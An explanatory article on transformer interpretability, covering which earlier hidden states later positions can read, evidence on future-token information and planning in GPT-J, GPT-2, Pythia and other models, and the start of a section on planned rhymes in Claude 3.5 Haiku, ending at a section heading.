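# Plans and unchosen alternatives in a transformer's earlier hidden states, and what later positions can read of them

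## How later positions read earlier hidden states

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost every current language model. It writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and to produce each token it computes a series of long vectors called hidden states. These states often hold more information than the next token requires. Researchers have found traces in them of words the model would write several tokens later, and of unchosen alternatives, which are continuations it could have written but did not.

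If a user asks a model why it wrote "mango", the model's answer can draw on the actual cause only if the state that produced the word is still available to it. Otherwise, the model can only infer a likely cause from the visible text, as anyone else with the text could. The architecture determines which earlier states a later computation can read and at what stage. Whether a trained model uses those states has to be tested by experiment.

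### Tokens, blocks and the cache

A token's position is its place in the text, counted from left to right. At each position, the model looks up a vector for the token, called its embedding. The vector then passes through L blocks (96 in GPT-3), each consisting of an attention step followed by a feed-forward step. Each step adds its output to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), and they point out that whatever a block adds stays in the sum unless a later block deletes it. The hidden state at a position is the value of the sum after a given block. After the last block, a final matrix converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

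Only attention moves information between positions, since the feed-forward step works on each position separately. An attention step contains several heads, and each head computes three smaller vectors from the state at each position: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. The better a key matches, the more weight its position gets. The head then adds up the weighted values and writes the result into the residual stream at the current position. So an earlier position's key affects how much later positions attend to it, and its value determines what they receive.

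Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so its keys and values never change once the model has computed them. During generation, the model stores them in the key-value cache and adds a new set for each token. Keys and values are fixed projections of the hidden states. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recomputed them from those states in the full-attention layers of six models, with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, and the results matched the cached entries exactly. The cache contains part of the information in earlier hidden states and nothing else.

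### The reading rule

The hidden state at position i after block m is h(i, m), and h(i, 0) is the embedding. The attention step of block m+1 computes position i's key and value from h(i, m), so a later position reads h(i, m) directly only in the attention step of its own block m+1. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) expresses the same rule as an arrow from layer ℓ at one position to layer ℓ+1 at another.

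Later positions can read every hidden state except h(i, L), the output of the final block. No block L+1 exists to compute keys or values from it, so it is used only to predict the next token. A later position reads h(i, m) at block m+1, which leaves only L − m blocks, including block m+1, to use what it read.

Suppose a model with four blocks processes the text "Her favourite fruit is the mango", with one token per word. The word "the" is at position 5, where the model predicts "mango" for position 6. Position 6 and later positions can read position 5 as follows.

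| State at position 5 | Block that reads it at later positions | Blocks left to act on it |
|---|---|---|
| h(5, 0), the embedding of "the" | block 1 | 4 |
| h(5, 1) | block 2 | 3 |
| h(5, 2) | block 3 | 2 |
| h(5, 3) | block 4 | 1 |
| h(5, 4), which yields the probabilities | none | 0 |

Suppose "mango" first becomes identifiable at position 5 after block 2. A later position can read it at block 3 and use it in blocks 3 and 4. If "mango" becomes identifiable only after block 3, the later position can first read it at block 4, which leaves a single feed-forward step to use it. If block 4 itself makes "mango" the leading candidate, no later position can read that fact from the state.

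Passing the information along in stages runs into the same limit, because each move to a later position also moves it up a block. For example, block 2 at position 6 can read h(5, 1) and write what it found into h(6, 2), which block 3 at position 7 can then read. Later positions have more chances to read information that an early block adds. If no block deletes what block 1 added at position 5, it is present in h(5, 1), h(5, 2) and h(5, 3), which gives later positions three chances to read it.

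The blogger nostalgebraist, in *information flow in transformers*, describes the result as a trade-off. Data from later blocks is stronger because more computation has gone into it, but it leaves less time for further processing. The same post attributes this design to training, since during generation the deep states of all earlier positions are already in memory and could be used. If block 1 at position 6 needed the output of block 4 at position 5, the model would have to finish each position before starting the next. Under the actual rule, it can run block 1 at all positions of a training text at once, then block 2, and so on. This parallelism is a large part of why transformers displaced older recurrent networks.

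### What remains of the step that wrote a word

The state that produced "mango" belongs to position 5 and depends only on the first five tokens. If someone replaces "mango" with "pear" at position 6, every state at position 5 stays the same. The same holds for prefill, which is text that someone else places in the model's turn as if the model had written it. Processing a given text and generating it are the same computation, as nostalgebraist also stresses, and Qasim and colleagues write that the next-token probabilities depend on the hidden states "independent of how that state was produced". So no flag in the hidden states marks a word as the model's own. But if position 5 strongly favoured "mango" and the text continues with "pear", a later position could in principle read both facts and detect the mismatch, which experiments with inserted words try to exploit.

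The exact output probabilities are lost after one step because they are computed from h(5, 4), which later positions cannot read. Later positions can read its precursor, h(5, 3), which is often close. Researchers can apply the final matrix to a state from one or more blocks below the top and get a rough version of the eventual prediction, a technique called the logit lens. In a model with dozens of blocks, the last block usually does only part of the work of forming the prediction, so the runner-up words may still be legible one block down. However, a later position can read them there only at its own last block, where almost no computation is left to compare them or put them into words.

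Then there is the sampler, a piece of ordinary code outside the network that picks the token. Say the probabilities are 0.40 for "mango", 0.35 for "pear" and 0.25 for everything else. The sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1 and returns "mango" for anything below 0.40, "pear" for anything from there to 0.75, and some other word above that. It draws 0.31. The model receives the token "mango" as its next input and never receives the 0.31. No hidden state contains the draw, at any position or block. A full answer to "why mango and not pear?" would have to include it, so the best that even a perfectly introspective model could offer is that both words were likely and chance decided. (When developers set the sampler to take the most probable token every time, there is no draw and this gap closes.)

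The token is also the only thing passed from late blocks back to early ones, so a result computed in a late block can reach an early block only if the model writes it out as text. Tirosh and colleagues calculate that one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the hidden state behind it is a vector of thousands of numbers. The token does not include the other candidates or their probabilities.

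*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models fail two-step questions because they finish the first step too late, after the blocks that could have done the second. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", for example, a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. In six models from the Llama and Pythia families, the performer's name typically emerged in early blocks at the last token of "Imagine", and the spouse's name in later blocks at the end of the prompt. The researchers then collected questions that a model failed even though it could answer both halves separately. They reran each prompt with a state from a late block inserted at an earlier block of the same position, which gave the model extra blocks to work with. This repaired between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position.

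These percentages are upper bounds, because a failure counted as repaired if any combination of source block and target block gave the right answer, and a 32-block model has hundreds of combinations. In Llama 3 8B, the name first appeared at block 11.9 on average in failures and 8.9 in successes, but in two of the six models it appeared slightly earlier in failures. Still, an extra pass through the model's existing blocks could not repair a failure if the model lacked the missing fact. Writing "John Lennon" into the text has a similar effect, because the name then passes through all L blocks.

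Several groups have tried to remove the limit by changing the architecture. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, let every block read a mixture of all the earlier positions' states, including the deepest. On a task that required following a walker through 100 random moves on a small grid, their network reached 100% accuracy and a standard transformer reached 68%. Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues (2026), in *The Recurrent Transformer*, made a smaller change, computing each block's keys and values from its output instead of its input. With 300 million parameters, their 6-block version predicted text better than a standard 24-block one. Tirosh and colleagues feed the 1,024 most probable next tokens back in along with the chosen one, so that the alternatives remain available after the step. All three are good evidence that later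 positions in a standard transformer lack access to useful information. They are not evidence about GPT-2, Llama or Qwen in particular, which have no such channel.

### Narrower channels in real models

Keys and values are usually much smaller than the state they come from. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a 52-block model with a state of 6,656 numbers and two key-value heads of 128 numbers each, so in each block a later position reads 256 numbers for an earlier position's keys and 256 for its values. The 32-block model in *ZGCM-1* (2026) has a state of 4,096 numbers, and each block caches 1,024 numbers for keys and 1,024 for values per position. Training determines what information the projections keep. A researcher with access to the full state can find information that one block's keys and values omit, though the following block has its own projections and may pick it up.

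Many recent models also limit how far back most blocks can look. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes five local blocks, which see only the last 1,024 tokens, for every global block, which sees the whole context. *ZGCM-1* uses the same ratio with a 128-token window, and its global blocks are numbers 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30. Under the reading rule, if a user asks about a word 500 tokens back, the model can directly read only the states that enter those five blocks, which are the outputs of blocks 5, 11, 17, 23 and 29. It can directly read the outputs of blocks 30 and 31 only within the 128-token window. Google's model card for *Gemma 4 31B* specifies a global final block, which keeps the next-to-last state readable from anywhere in the context.

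The smallest Gemma 4 models are an exception because some of their blocks share keys and values. According to Sebastian Raschka's explainer *kv sharing*, only the first 15 of Gemma 4 E2B's 35 blocks compute keys and values, and the other 20 reuse those of an earlier block. Later positions therefore can't read any state above the output of block 14, though they keep reading the shallower states up to the last block. Whether a later position can read a state depends on the model and on the distance between the two positions, which is worth checking before drawing conclusions from a plan found in block 30.

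### Looking into a state and changing it

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a hidden state, such as which word the model will write three tokens later. If the probe beats a sensible baseline on new texts, the information is present in a form that the classifier can extract. The baseline matters a great deal because a probe can score well just by recognising the topic. A text about fruit makes "mango" more likely whether or not the model has settled on that word. Success also doesn't show that the model uses the information, and failure is only weak evidence that the information is absent. Biran and colleagues used a different decoder, which inserts a hidden state into a second prompt and has the model describe it. They recovered the final answer from the last position in 71% to 86% of the cases where the model went on to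 give that answer, but the answer must also have been present in the cases the decoder missed.

Activation patching tests whether a hidden state affects a model's output by copying that state from one run into another. *recall and regurgitation in gpt2* uses a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, for which the model gives "Paris" a probability of about 0.93. Adding noise to the tokens of "Eiffel" cuts that to about 0.1. Restoring a single clean state can bring "Paris" back, and works best at the last token of "Eiffel" around blocks ten to twenty and at the final token from about block thirty on. This shows where the relevant information is as it moves from the name to the point of prediction. Patching can mislead, because a state from another run can create a combination that never occurs naturally, and a model may have a second route to the same answer that hides the effect of blocking the first.

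In attention knockout, a related method, researchers leave the hidden state alone but prevent one position from attending to another at chosen blocks. Biran and colleagues did this over windows of seven blocks to find where information about the song's performer passed to the end of the prompt. This method tests the question about "mango" more directly than ordinary patching does. The state h(5, 3) can help cause "mango" by feeding block 4 at position 5, even if no later position reads h(5, 3) itself. Patching h(5, 3) would therefore show a large effect whether or not later positions read it. Preventing later positions from attending to position 5 would show whether the reading matters.

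Steering means adding a chosen vector to a hidden state to push the output in some direction. A common method is to take the average state over prompts that lead to one outcome, subtract the average over prompts that lead to another, scale the difference, and add it at a single position and block. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) uses this method with a scale of 1.5. It argues that if changing an early position alters a later word in a predictable way, the early position must have held a representation of that word. This is persuasive up to a point, but a large enough push can also plant information that was not there before, and the model may respond to it just as it would to a changed prompt. The evidence is stronger when removing a direction that was already active makes the expected word disappear.

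An attribution graph maps how a model's internal features raised or lowered one another on the way to an output. Researchers first train a substitute for the model's feed-forward steps, built from a large set of features that each respond to something fairly recognisable, such as words that rhyme with a given sound. They then trace how much each active feature contributed to the next. Unlike the other methods, a graph can suggest a mechanism that nobody thought to test for. But it describes the substitute, which imitates the original imperfectly, and the usual version treats the attention weights as fixed, so it cannot explain why a later position attended to an earlier one. Training the substitute also takes days on a high-end processor even for a model of modest size, according to Maar and colleagues. Researchers generally treat a graph as a hypothesis and check it by intervening in the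 real model.

### Planning, and four questions to ask about it

Maar and colleagues define forward planning as creating representations at earlier positions that encode properties of a later word, and backward planning as using those representations to generate the words in between. They call planning successful only if the early representation helps cause the later word and the words in between make that word more likely. For simplicity, this section includes the causal requirement in the definitions themselves. Forward planning here means that an earlier state represents a later word and helps cause it, and backward planning means that the same representation also shapes the words leading up to it. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to choose "rabbit" before it begins a line of verse and then writes a line that can end with that word. A planning site is a position and block where changing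 the state changes the planned word.

Claims about plans and unchosen alternatives tend to run together four questions that have separate answers.

- **Is the information present?** Probes and other decoders address this, subject to the worry about baselines.
- **Is it readable?** This is mostly a matter of looking up the block and applying the reading rule, with allowance for local windows and shared keys. A plan that appears only in the output of the final block fails here, however clearly a probe detects it.
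- **Is it used?** Patching, steering and knockout address this, and it pays to ask "used for what?" A state may help produce the next token and play no part in anything afterwards.
- **Can the model report it?** A true answer to "why did you write that?" is not enough to show this.

Later positions can leave much of what they are able to read unused. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) replaced the earlier tokens' states with random vectors in up to the top 30% of layers, and four models of 6 to 7 billion parameters lost little or no accuracy on the tasks. It also swapped the state of "Italy" for that of "France" in "What is the capital of Italy?". The answer was still Rome when the swap was made in the top third of the layers, but changed to Paris when it was made further down. By the reading rule, nearly all of those upper states were available to later positions, which evidently already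 had the information they needed. A question about the model's own earlier choice might draw on these states more than a question about capitals does, but the architecture alone doesn't show that it would.

The last question is the hardest to test, because the visible text is usually enough to support a good explanation. When asked about "mango", a model can correctly say that the sentence called for a fruit without reading the hidden state at position 5. This is called reconstruction, because the model infers a likely cause from the text instead of reading the state that held it. To distinguish reconstruction from recall, an experimenter has to change the earlier state while keeping the text the same, or change the word while keeping the preceding state the same, and then check whether the model's answer depends on the state or the text.

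## Future tokens decoded from single hidden states in GPT-J, GPT-2 and Pythia

The most direct way to look for information about later words is to take one hidden state from the middle of a text and try to decode tokens beyond the next one. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) does this with GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 blocks. In one example, GPT-J continues the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The state at "in" produces "New", and the experiment tests whether "York" and "City" can also be decoded from it.

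### Decoding "York" from the state that produces "New"

Pal and colleagues compared four decoders. The simplest is a trained matrix that converts the state at "in" directly into scores for all 50,400 tokens in the vocabulary. A variant predicts the final block's output at the next token, "New", and applies GPT-J's own output matrix to that prediction. Both decoders are linear and use only the state at "in".

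The remaining two methods use GPT-J as the decoder. The researchers ran the model on an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and replaced the state at its last token with the state from "in", taken from the same block. If the model then produces "New York City", the transplanted state probably supplied the information, since the prompt doesn't mention New York. A hand-written prompt may work poorly, so they also trained a soft prompt for each block, which consists of ten vectors in place of words. Training adjusts these vectors, but not GPT-J's weights, until the transplanted run predicts the same tokens as the original run.

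The test set was 1,000 positions from the Pile, the text collection GPT-J was trained on. The table shows how often each decoder's top choice matched GPT-J's, using the best block for each method.

| Decoder | Next token | Second token ahead | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | 97.0% | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |
| Hand-written prompt | 97.0% | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| Linear, through the later state | 98.0% | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
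| Linear, straight to the vocabulary | 85.7% | 27.5% | 19.4% | 14.7% |

The 48% figure in the abstract of *Future Lens* is the soft prompt's result on the second token ahead. It measures agreement with GPT-J's own prediction rather than with the original text. The test set contains only positions where GPT-J predicted the next token correctly, which probably leaves out many harder ones.

A bigger qualification is that the soft prompt is tested with the intervening words supplied. To test it on "York", the researchers first add "New" to the text, and to test it on "City" they add "New York". A model can predict "City" after "New York" with little other information. The table is consistent with the added words improving accuracy. The hand-written prompt improves from 20.8% to 36.5% as it receives more of the intervening words, while the linear decoders, which receive none, lose almost half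 their accuracy.

The baseline was a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it using counts from 900,000 documents. It scored 20.1% on the second token ahead. The hand-written prompt scored barely higher, the linear decoders reached 27% to 29%, and the soft prompt more than doubled the baseline. Pal and colleagues give no comparable baseline for the third and fourth tokens, where a fair one would have to use the same two or three words as the soft prompt. The linear results on the second token are probably the most reliable evidence that the state itself contains information about a later word, and the effect is fairly modest.

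Fixed names such as "New York" don't seem to explain the soft prompt's accuracy, which was 44% on names of several tokens, slightly lower than its overall figure. Accuracy varied much more with the model's confidence. The soft prompt got the second token right 26% of the time when confidence was below 30%, and 95% of the time when confidence was above 90%.

### The peak at block 14

Accuracy for the next token is highest at the last block. For the second token ahead, the soft prompt's accuracy is highest at block 14 of 28. Later positions can read h(i, 14) at block 15, which leaves 14 blocks that can use it.

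The decoder partly causes this peak. In the transplant experiments, the model predicts "York" one position after the transplanted state, so it can get information from that state only through attention. At that next position, only one block can still use a state from block 27, and none can use a state from block 28. For example, with the paper's prompt "Marty McFly from", the soft prompt recovers "Back to the Future" from block 25. From block 28 it still produces "Back", which comes directly from the transplanted state, but the next word is "future" instead of "to".

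The drop in the upper blocks therefore doesn't show that the information has left the state. The experiment tests both whether an earlier state contains information about coming words and whether later positions can read it. In GPT-J they evidently can, at least with the help of a trained soft prompt, but the experiment doesn't show whether they do so in ordinary text.

*Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) observes that ordinary models hold a lot of information about future tokens, so it trains them to produce several tokens at a time. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) applies a linear decoder like the one in *Future Lens* to the choice between "a" and "an". It finds a forecast of the following word in late layers, which leaves later positions fewer layers in which to use it.

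### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Training scores a model only on its next-token predictions, so it isn't obvious why a hidden state should contain information about later tokens. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position because later positions will need it, even if it is useless for the next token. With breadcrumbs, the model computes features to predict the next token, and the same features also help at later positions. For example, to choose "New" after "Madison Square Garden is located in", a model may first have to work out that the place is New York City. "York" can then be decoded from the same hidden state, even though the model did nothing to prepare for it.

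Training allows for both. The loss penalizes giving the actual next token a low probability, and training sums it over all positions. Since attention at position 9 reads states from position 5, the loss at position 9 depends partly on what the model computed at position 5. If θᵢ is the weights as used at position i and ℓⱼ is the loss at position j, the total gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, is the sum of ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ over all pairs with j ≥ i. The terms with j = i improve each position's own prediction, while those with j > i change the computation at an earlier position to improve the prediction at a later one. The j > i terms are the ones that can produce pre-caching.

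Myopic training deletes the terms with j > i. When the model runs, later positions still read earlier states, but their losses no longer influence how the model computes those states. A myopic model can use breadcrumbs, but training never rewards it for pre-caching. Wu and colleagues measure how much pre-caching matters for a given architecture and type of data with what they call the myopia gap, the difference in loss between the best myopic model and the best ordinary one.

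A synthetic task that practically requires pre-caching tests whether transformers can learn to do it at all. Each position n receives a random number xₙ and a switch that is on with probability p. The correct output is xₙ if the switch is off, and sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀) if it is on. A two-block transformer can solve this by computing sin(10xₙ) in block 1 at every position, although the current output doesn't use it, and having block 2 at later positions read ten of these values and add them up. Without pre-caching, block 2 would have to read the ten raw numbers and compute all the sines in one step, which is much harder for a network of the same size.

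Linear probes found sin(10xₙ) in the ordinary model's state after block 1, the deepest state that later positions in a two-block model can read. The correlation between x and sin(10x) is close to zero, so a linear probe could not have computed the sine from x itself. At p = 0.01, the lowest value tested, about 90% of the sines serve no later position, and the paper reports that the model pre-caches even when a value may never be useful. Myopic models did significantly worse on the task.

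### Losses in GPT-2 and Pythia

For natural language, Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens. They compared an ordinary model and a myopic one with a third that could not attend to earlier positions.

| Model | Can read earlier positions | Later losses shape earlier states | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | yes | 3.28 |
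| Myopic | yes | no | 3.40 |
| Transformer bigram | no | no | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12. Because the loss is a negative logarithm, a gap of this size means the myopic model typically gave the correct token about 11% less probability. Removing all access to earlier positions raised the loss by 2.05. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context, even though it was not trained to prepare any state for later use.

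The researchers also tested whether the ordinary model gives up accuracy on the next token to store information for later. They trained another model solely for next-token accuracy, while letting it read its past from the frozen ordinary model. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 better than the ordinary model's, so the ordinary model gives up very little accuracy. The myopic model does better than the ordinary one at the very start of a text, where there is little past to read, but soon falls behind.

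The same group then tested Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap increased with size from 70 million parameters upwards, and they conclude that pre-caching becomes more important with scale. The models started from ordinary pretrained checkpoints and were then trained on only 10 million more sequences, using either myopic or ordinary training. The myopic versions may have inherited features that pre-caching had already built, which would make the gap too small, or lost some performance just from the change of method, which would make it too large. The trend is suggestive, but even the largest of these models is small by current standards.

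The effect was much larger for arithmetic at the same model size. After training on products of numbers with up to eight digits, the ordinary GPT-2 model multiplied a four-digit number by an eight-digit one correctly 99% of the time, and the myopic model 26% of the time. The researchers also padded numbers of up to five digits with zeros to a length of ten. Padding zeros are easy to predict, so an ordinary model can use those positions to prepare the answer. Padding improved the ordinary model's accuracy but lowered the myopic model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers from 39% to 5%. A small transformer can evidently pre-cache a great deal when later tokens need a calculation that is hard to finish at one position, though most ordinary text seems to require this much less often.

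### A third source, and a larger gap in children's stories

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third explanation, which they call circuit sharing. Because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, a model that computes a feature to help predict the next token at some positions will tend to compute it at others too, including ones where it has no use.

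Rofin and colleagues' clearest case is a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. At any point in a game, some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next. The model's states still represent those squares, though less accurately than the squares that matter. Rofin and colleagues retrained the model and tracked how much each part of the gradient contributed to representing the irrelevant squares. The contribution from the next token's loss was indistinguishable from zero, the one from pre-caching was small and positive, and the one from circuit sharing appeared to be larger. So pre-caching is only one possible reason why a probe might find information that isn't needed to predict the next token.

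Rofin and colleagues also trained tiny language models on simple children's stories and found a far larger myopia gap than Wu and colleagues did. The loss was 3.29 for myopic models and 2.53 for ordinary ones, a difference of 0.76. This seems to conflict with the idea that pre-caching matters little in small models. However, the two groups used different data and models, and they also seem to have blocked the gradient at different points. Wu and colleagues cut it before the key and value projections, so later losses could still train the projections to extract useful information. Rofin and colleagues describe a cut after the projections, which would prevent that training and make earlier states harder to read. Some of the extra loss may come from this rather than from the lack of pre-caching. Probes for grammatical features, such as parts of speech, did about equally well on both kinds of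 model, so the myopic models were not missing simple syntax.

Their experiment on Gemma 2 2B bears most directly on *Future Lens*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a hidden state into many separate features, and switched off one feature at a time to compare its effect on the predictions at all later positions with its effect on the next token. They then trained linear decoders for tokens up to five places further ahead and measured how heavily the decoders relied on each feature. The correlation was negative at every distance, meaning that features that mattered mostly to later positions tended to contribute less to decoding future tokens than features that mattered mostly to the next token.

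Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It is good evidence about what linear decoders pick up in ordinary text, but Gemma 2 may still have pre-cached features. The features with the most extreme ratios, in either direction, tended to concern code and other formal structure. A decoder trained on general text is unlikely to rely much on a feature that is active only in the occasional passage where preparation helps.

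### How far ahead the signal reaches in ordinary text

*Future Lens* stopped at the fourth token. Ma and Rui (2026) probed further ahead in *Where's the Plan?*, as a control for an experiment on rhyme. They had models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families continue 1,200 sequences from the Pile, then trained linear probes on 1,000 of them to predict the token k places ahead. On the remaining 200, accuracy fell steadily as k increased. At k = 8, the probes did no better at any layer than a unigram baseline, which uses only each token's overall frequency.

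The validation set contained about 21,000 tokens, so the measurement is precise. However, the probe may miss information in the state, because 1,000 training sequences provide few examples of most words in a large vocabulary, and a nonlinear decoder might have found more. The same kind of probe, trained on a similar number of examples, did far better on the rhyme word of a couplet about eight tokens away, so the small training set is unlikely to fully explain the weaker result here. In general text, a single state seems to hold little information that a linear probe can extract about the specific word eight tokens later.

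### Attributes of a whole response

A state could still contain broader information about what comes next. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, argue that a model plans part of its response as soon as it has read the prompt. They trained small neural-network probes on the states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict six attributes of the response:

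- its length in tokens
- the number of reasoning steps in a maths solution
- the animal that appears in a story
- the option chosen at the end of a multiple-choice explanation
- whether the answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether the model's verdict on a factual statement would match the truth

The probes beat random baselines on all the classification tasks. In chat models, their predictions of length and number of reasoning steps correlated strongly with the actual values. The probes also worked on other datasets for the same task, though less accurately. Length and reasoning steps were easiest to decode from the middle layers, and the choice of animal or answer from later ones, so the positions that generate the response can read most of this information.

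Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers. The estimates of base models had almost no correlation with the true lengths, and those of most chat models were only slightly better, while the probes did well. This is an early example of information that is present in a state and that the model fails to report. (Counting tokens is an unnatural task for a language model, so it may understate what models can report about themselves in general.)

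Random guessing is a weak baseline here. Anyone who reads the prompt can predict that a request for an essay will get a long answer and a request for a capital city a short one. A probe may therefore beat a random guess because the hidden state contains a good summary of the prompt, from which the probe itself learns to infer the length.

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions from hidden states with predictions from the text alone. Four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters wrote 2,000 stories, which an AI annotator divided into 23,355 events. It labelled each event by whether something changed within a character, between characters or in the world of the story. Probes on the hidden states predicted the types of at least the next four events better than the types' overall frequencies did. Other predictors were trained on numerical summaries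 of the story so far, produced by a separate text-embedding model. The hidden states were significantly better than both main text-based predictors only for the next event. For later events, most of what the probes found could have been inferred from the visible story.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) repeated the animal experiment, in which a model reads the first sentence of a story and writes a second that introduces a new animal. In Llama-3 8B the probe worked about as well as in the original study, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer but the first. To test causation directly, they then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal, and replaced the states at the last position of the first prompt with those from the second at all layers, so that every later position read the replaced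 keys and values. If those states fixed the choice of animal, the model should have written the second prompt's animal.

In every model tested, it did so in fewer than 10% of cases. More than 70% of the time the animal didn't change at all. So the information could be read at that position, but the copy there had little effect on the response. The rest of the prompt was still in place, and the model could work out a suitable animal again from the opening sentence when it reached the right point in the story. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a plan spread over several positions, but it does undermine the inference that a plan is stored wherever a probe can read it. Dong and colleagues had left the causal question open.

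### Why a predictable future is not yet a plan

Hanna and Ameisen illustrate the general problem with a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe on the state at "6" could predict 8, 10, 12 and 14. But the model only has to add two to the last number each time, so it doesn't need to represent 14 until it has written 12. The probe can learn the relation between 6 and 14 from its training data, so its prediction may come from a calculation that the model never did. An even simpler case is a model that always outputs the same word, where a probe could predict every future token even though the model does no planning.

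Ordinary language has many weaker regularities of this kind, such as words that tend to go with a topic or style. These regularities could account for much of the gradual decline with distance that Ma and Rui found.

An intervention can separate some of these cases. If the state at "6" held 14 as a goal, changing that representation should change the number that appears four steps later. A model that just adds two would have no such representation to change. Even a successful intervention wouldn't establish every kind of planning, as another example from Hanna and Ameisen shows. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That is forward planning. But "is" would follow "The capital of Texas" whatever the city was called, so the representation of "Austin" probably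 plays no part in producing "is", in which case the model isn't planning backward.

The results from GPT-J, GPT-2 and Pythia show that hidden states contain some information about the next few tokens, and that in ordinary text most of it is probably a by-product of predicting the immediate next token. They do not establish either kind of planning.

### Breadcrumbs are as readable as pre-cached information

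Later positions can also read by-products, because the reading rule does not depend on why training put the information there. In "Her favourite fruit is the mango", suppose again that "mango" becomes identifiable at position 5 after block 2. This information is a breadcrumb if it is there because blocks 3 and 4 need it to predict the next token, and pre-cached if it is there because a later sentence will need it. In both cases, later positions can read it from h(5, 2) at block 3.

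The myopic GPT-2 model shows that later positions can make good use of earlier states even when no later loss has shaped those states. Its loss was 1.93 lower than that of the model that could not read earlier positions. Some of that improvement must come just from seeing which words came before, since embeddings are readable states too. The experiment doesn't separate this from the use of information computed by the transformer blocks.

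If a user later asks why the model wrote "mango", the relevant information would mostly be a breadcrumb, because the model computed it in order to write "mango". A small myopia gap is therefore not evidence that the cause has become unreadable. The more likely problem is that the model never learned to retrieve it at later positions. The key and value projections pass on information that helped predict later text during training, and text rarely depends on why a model preferred one fruit to another several sentences earlier.

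## Planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A rhyming couplet is a better test for planning than ordinary text, because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the first line. A writer who ignores the rhyme until the last word may find that no rhyming word fits the sentence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes such couplets. Haiku is a small commercial model released in October 2024 by Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers work.

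The prompt was "A rhyming couplet:", followed by the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and a line break. Taking the most probable token at each step, Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Haiku could have improvised this line, writing six sensible words and only then looking for one that rhymed and made sense, or it could have chosen "rabbit" first and written towards it. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead.

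### From "it" to "rabbit"

To build the attribution graph, the researchers replaced Haiku's feed-forward steps with a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute with 30 million features. Each feature reads the hidden state at one block and can write to that block and all later ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) defines the strength of the arrow from a feature s to a feature t as A = a × w, where a is the activation of s and w is the total weight of all direct routes from s to t. A route can run through the residual stream or through the values that attention heads carry between positions. The strengths of the arrows arriving at a feature add up to its total input, so the researchers can work out how much each source contributed.

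They started from the output "rabbit" and traced the graph's arrows backwards. Features active on "it", near the end of the first line, feed features for words that rhyme with "eet", "it" or "et". These feed features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate features are active on the newline token between the lines, and they feed "say rabbit" features at "starving", the position that produces the last word. Other features in the graph promote parts of the sound, such as the "ab" in "grab".

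A candidate feature responds to its word in general, not only during planning. The "green" feature used in later tests, for example, responds to "green" in many contexts, including misspellings. Such a feature suggests a plan when it is active at a point where the word hasn't appeared and the next word will be something else.

The "habit" feature is good evidence that the rhyme was already influencing the model at the newline. Habits have nothing to do with carrots, so the feature makes sense only as a response to the sound of "grab it". The "rabbit" feature is weaker evidence, because the mention of a carrot might activate it whether or not the model is planning a rhyme.

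The newline is six positions before "starving", so the path from "rabbit" on the newline to "say rabbit" at "starving" must include at least one attention step. By the reading rule, that step cannot have read the output of the newline's final block. If the graph is right, the plan was in a state that later positions could read, and at least one of them read it.

The candidate features must also lie at an intermediate depth. They depend on information from "it", which takes at least one block to reach the newline, and a later position needs at least one more block to read them. This fits a pattern that Lindsey and colleagues describe in many of their graphs, where the last position has important features at every depth, while earlier positions usually have them only in the earlier layers.

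### Changing the plan at the newline

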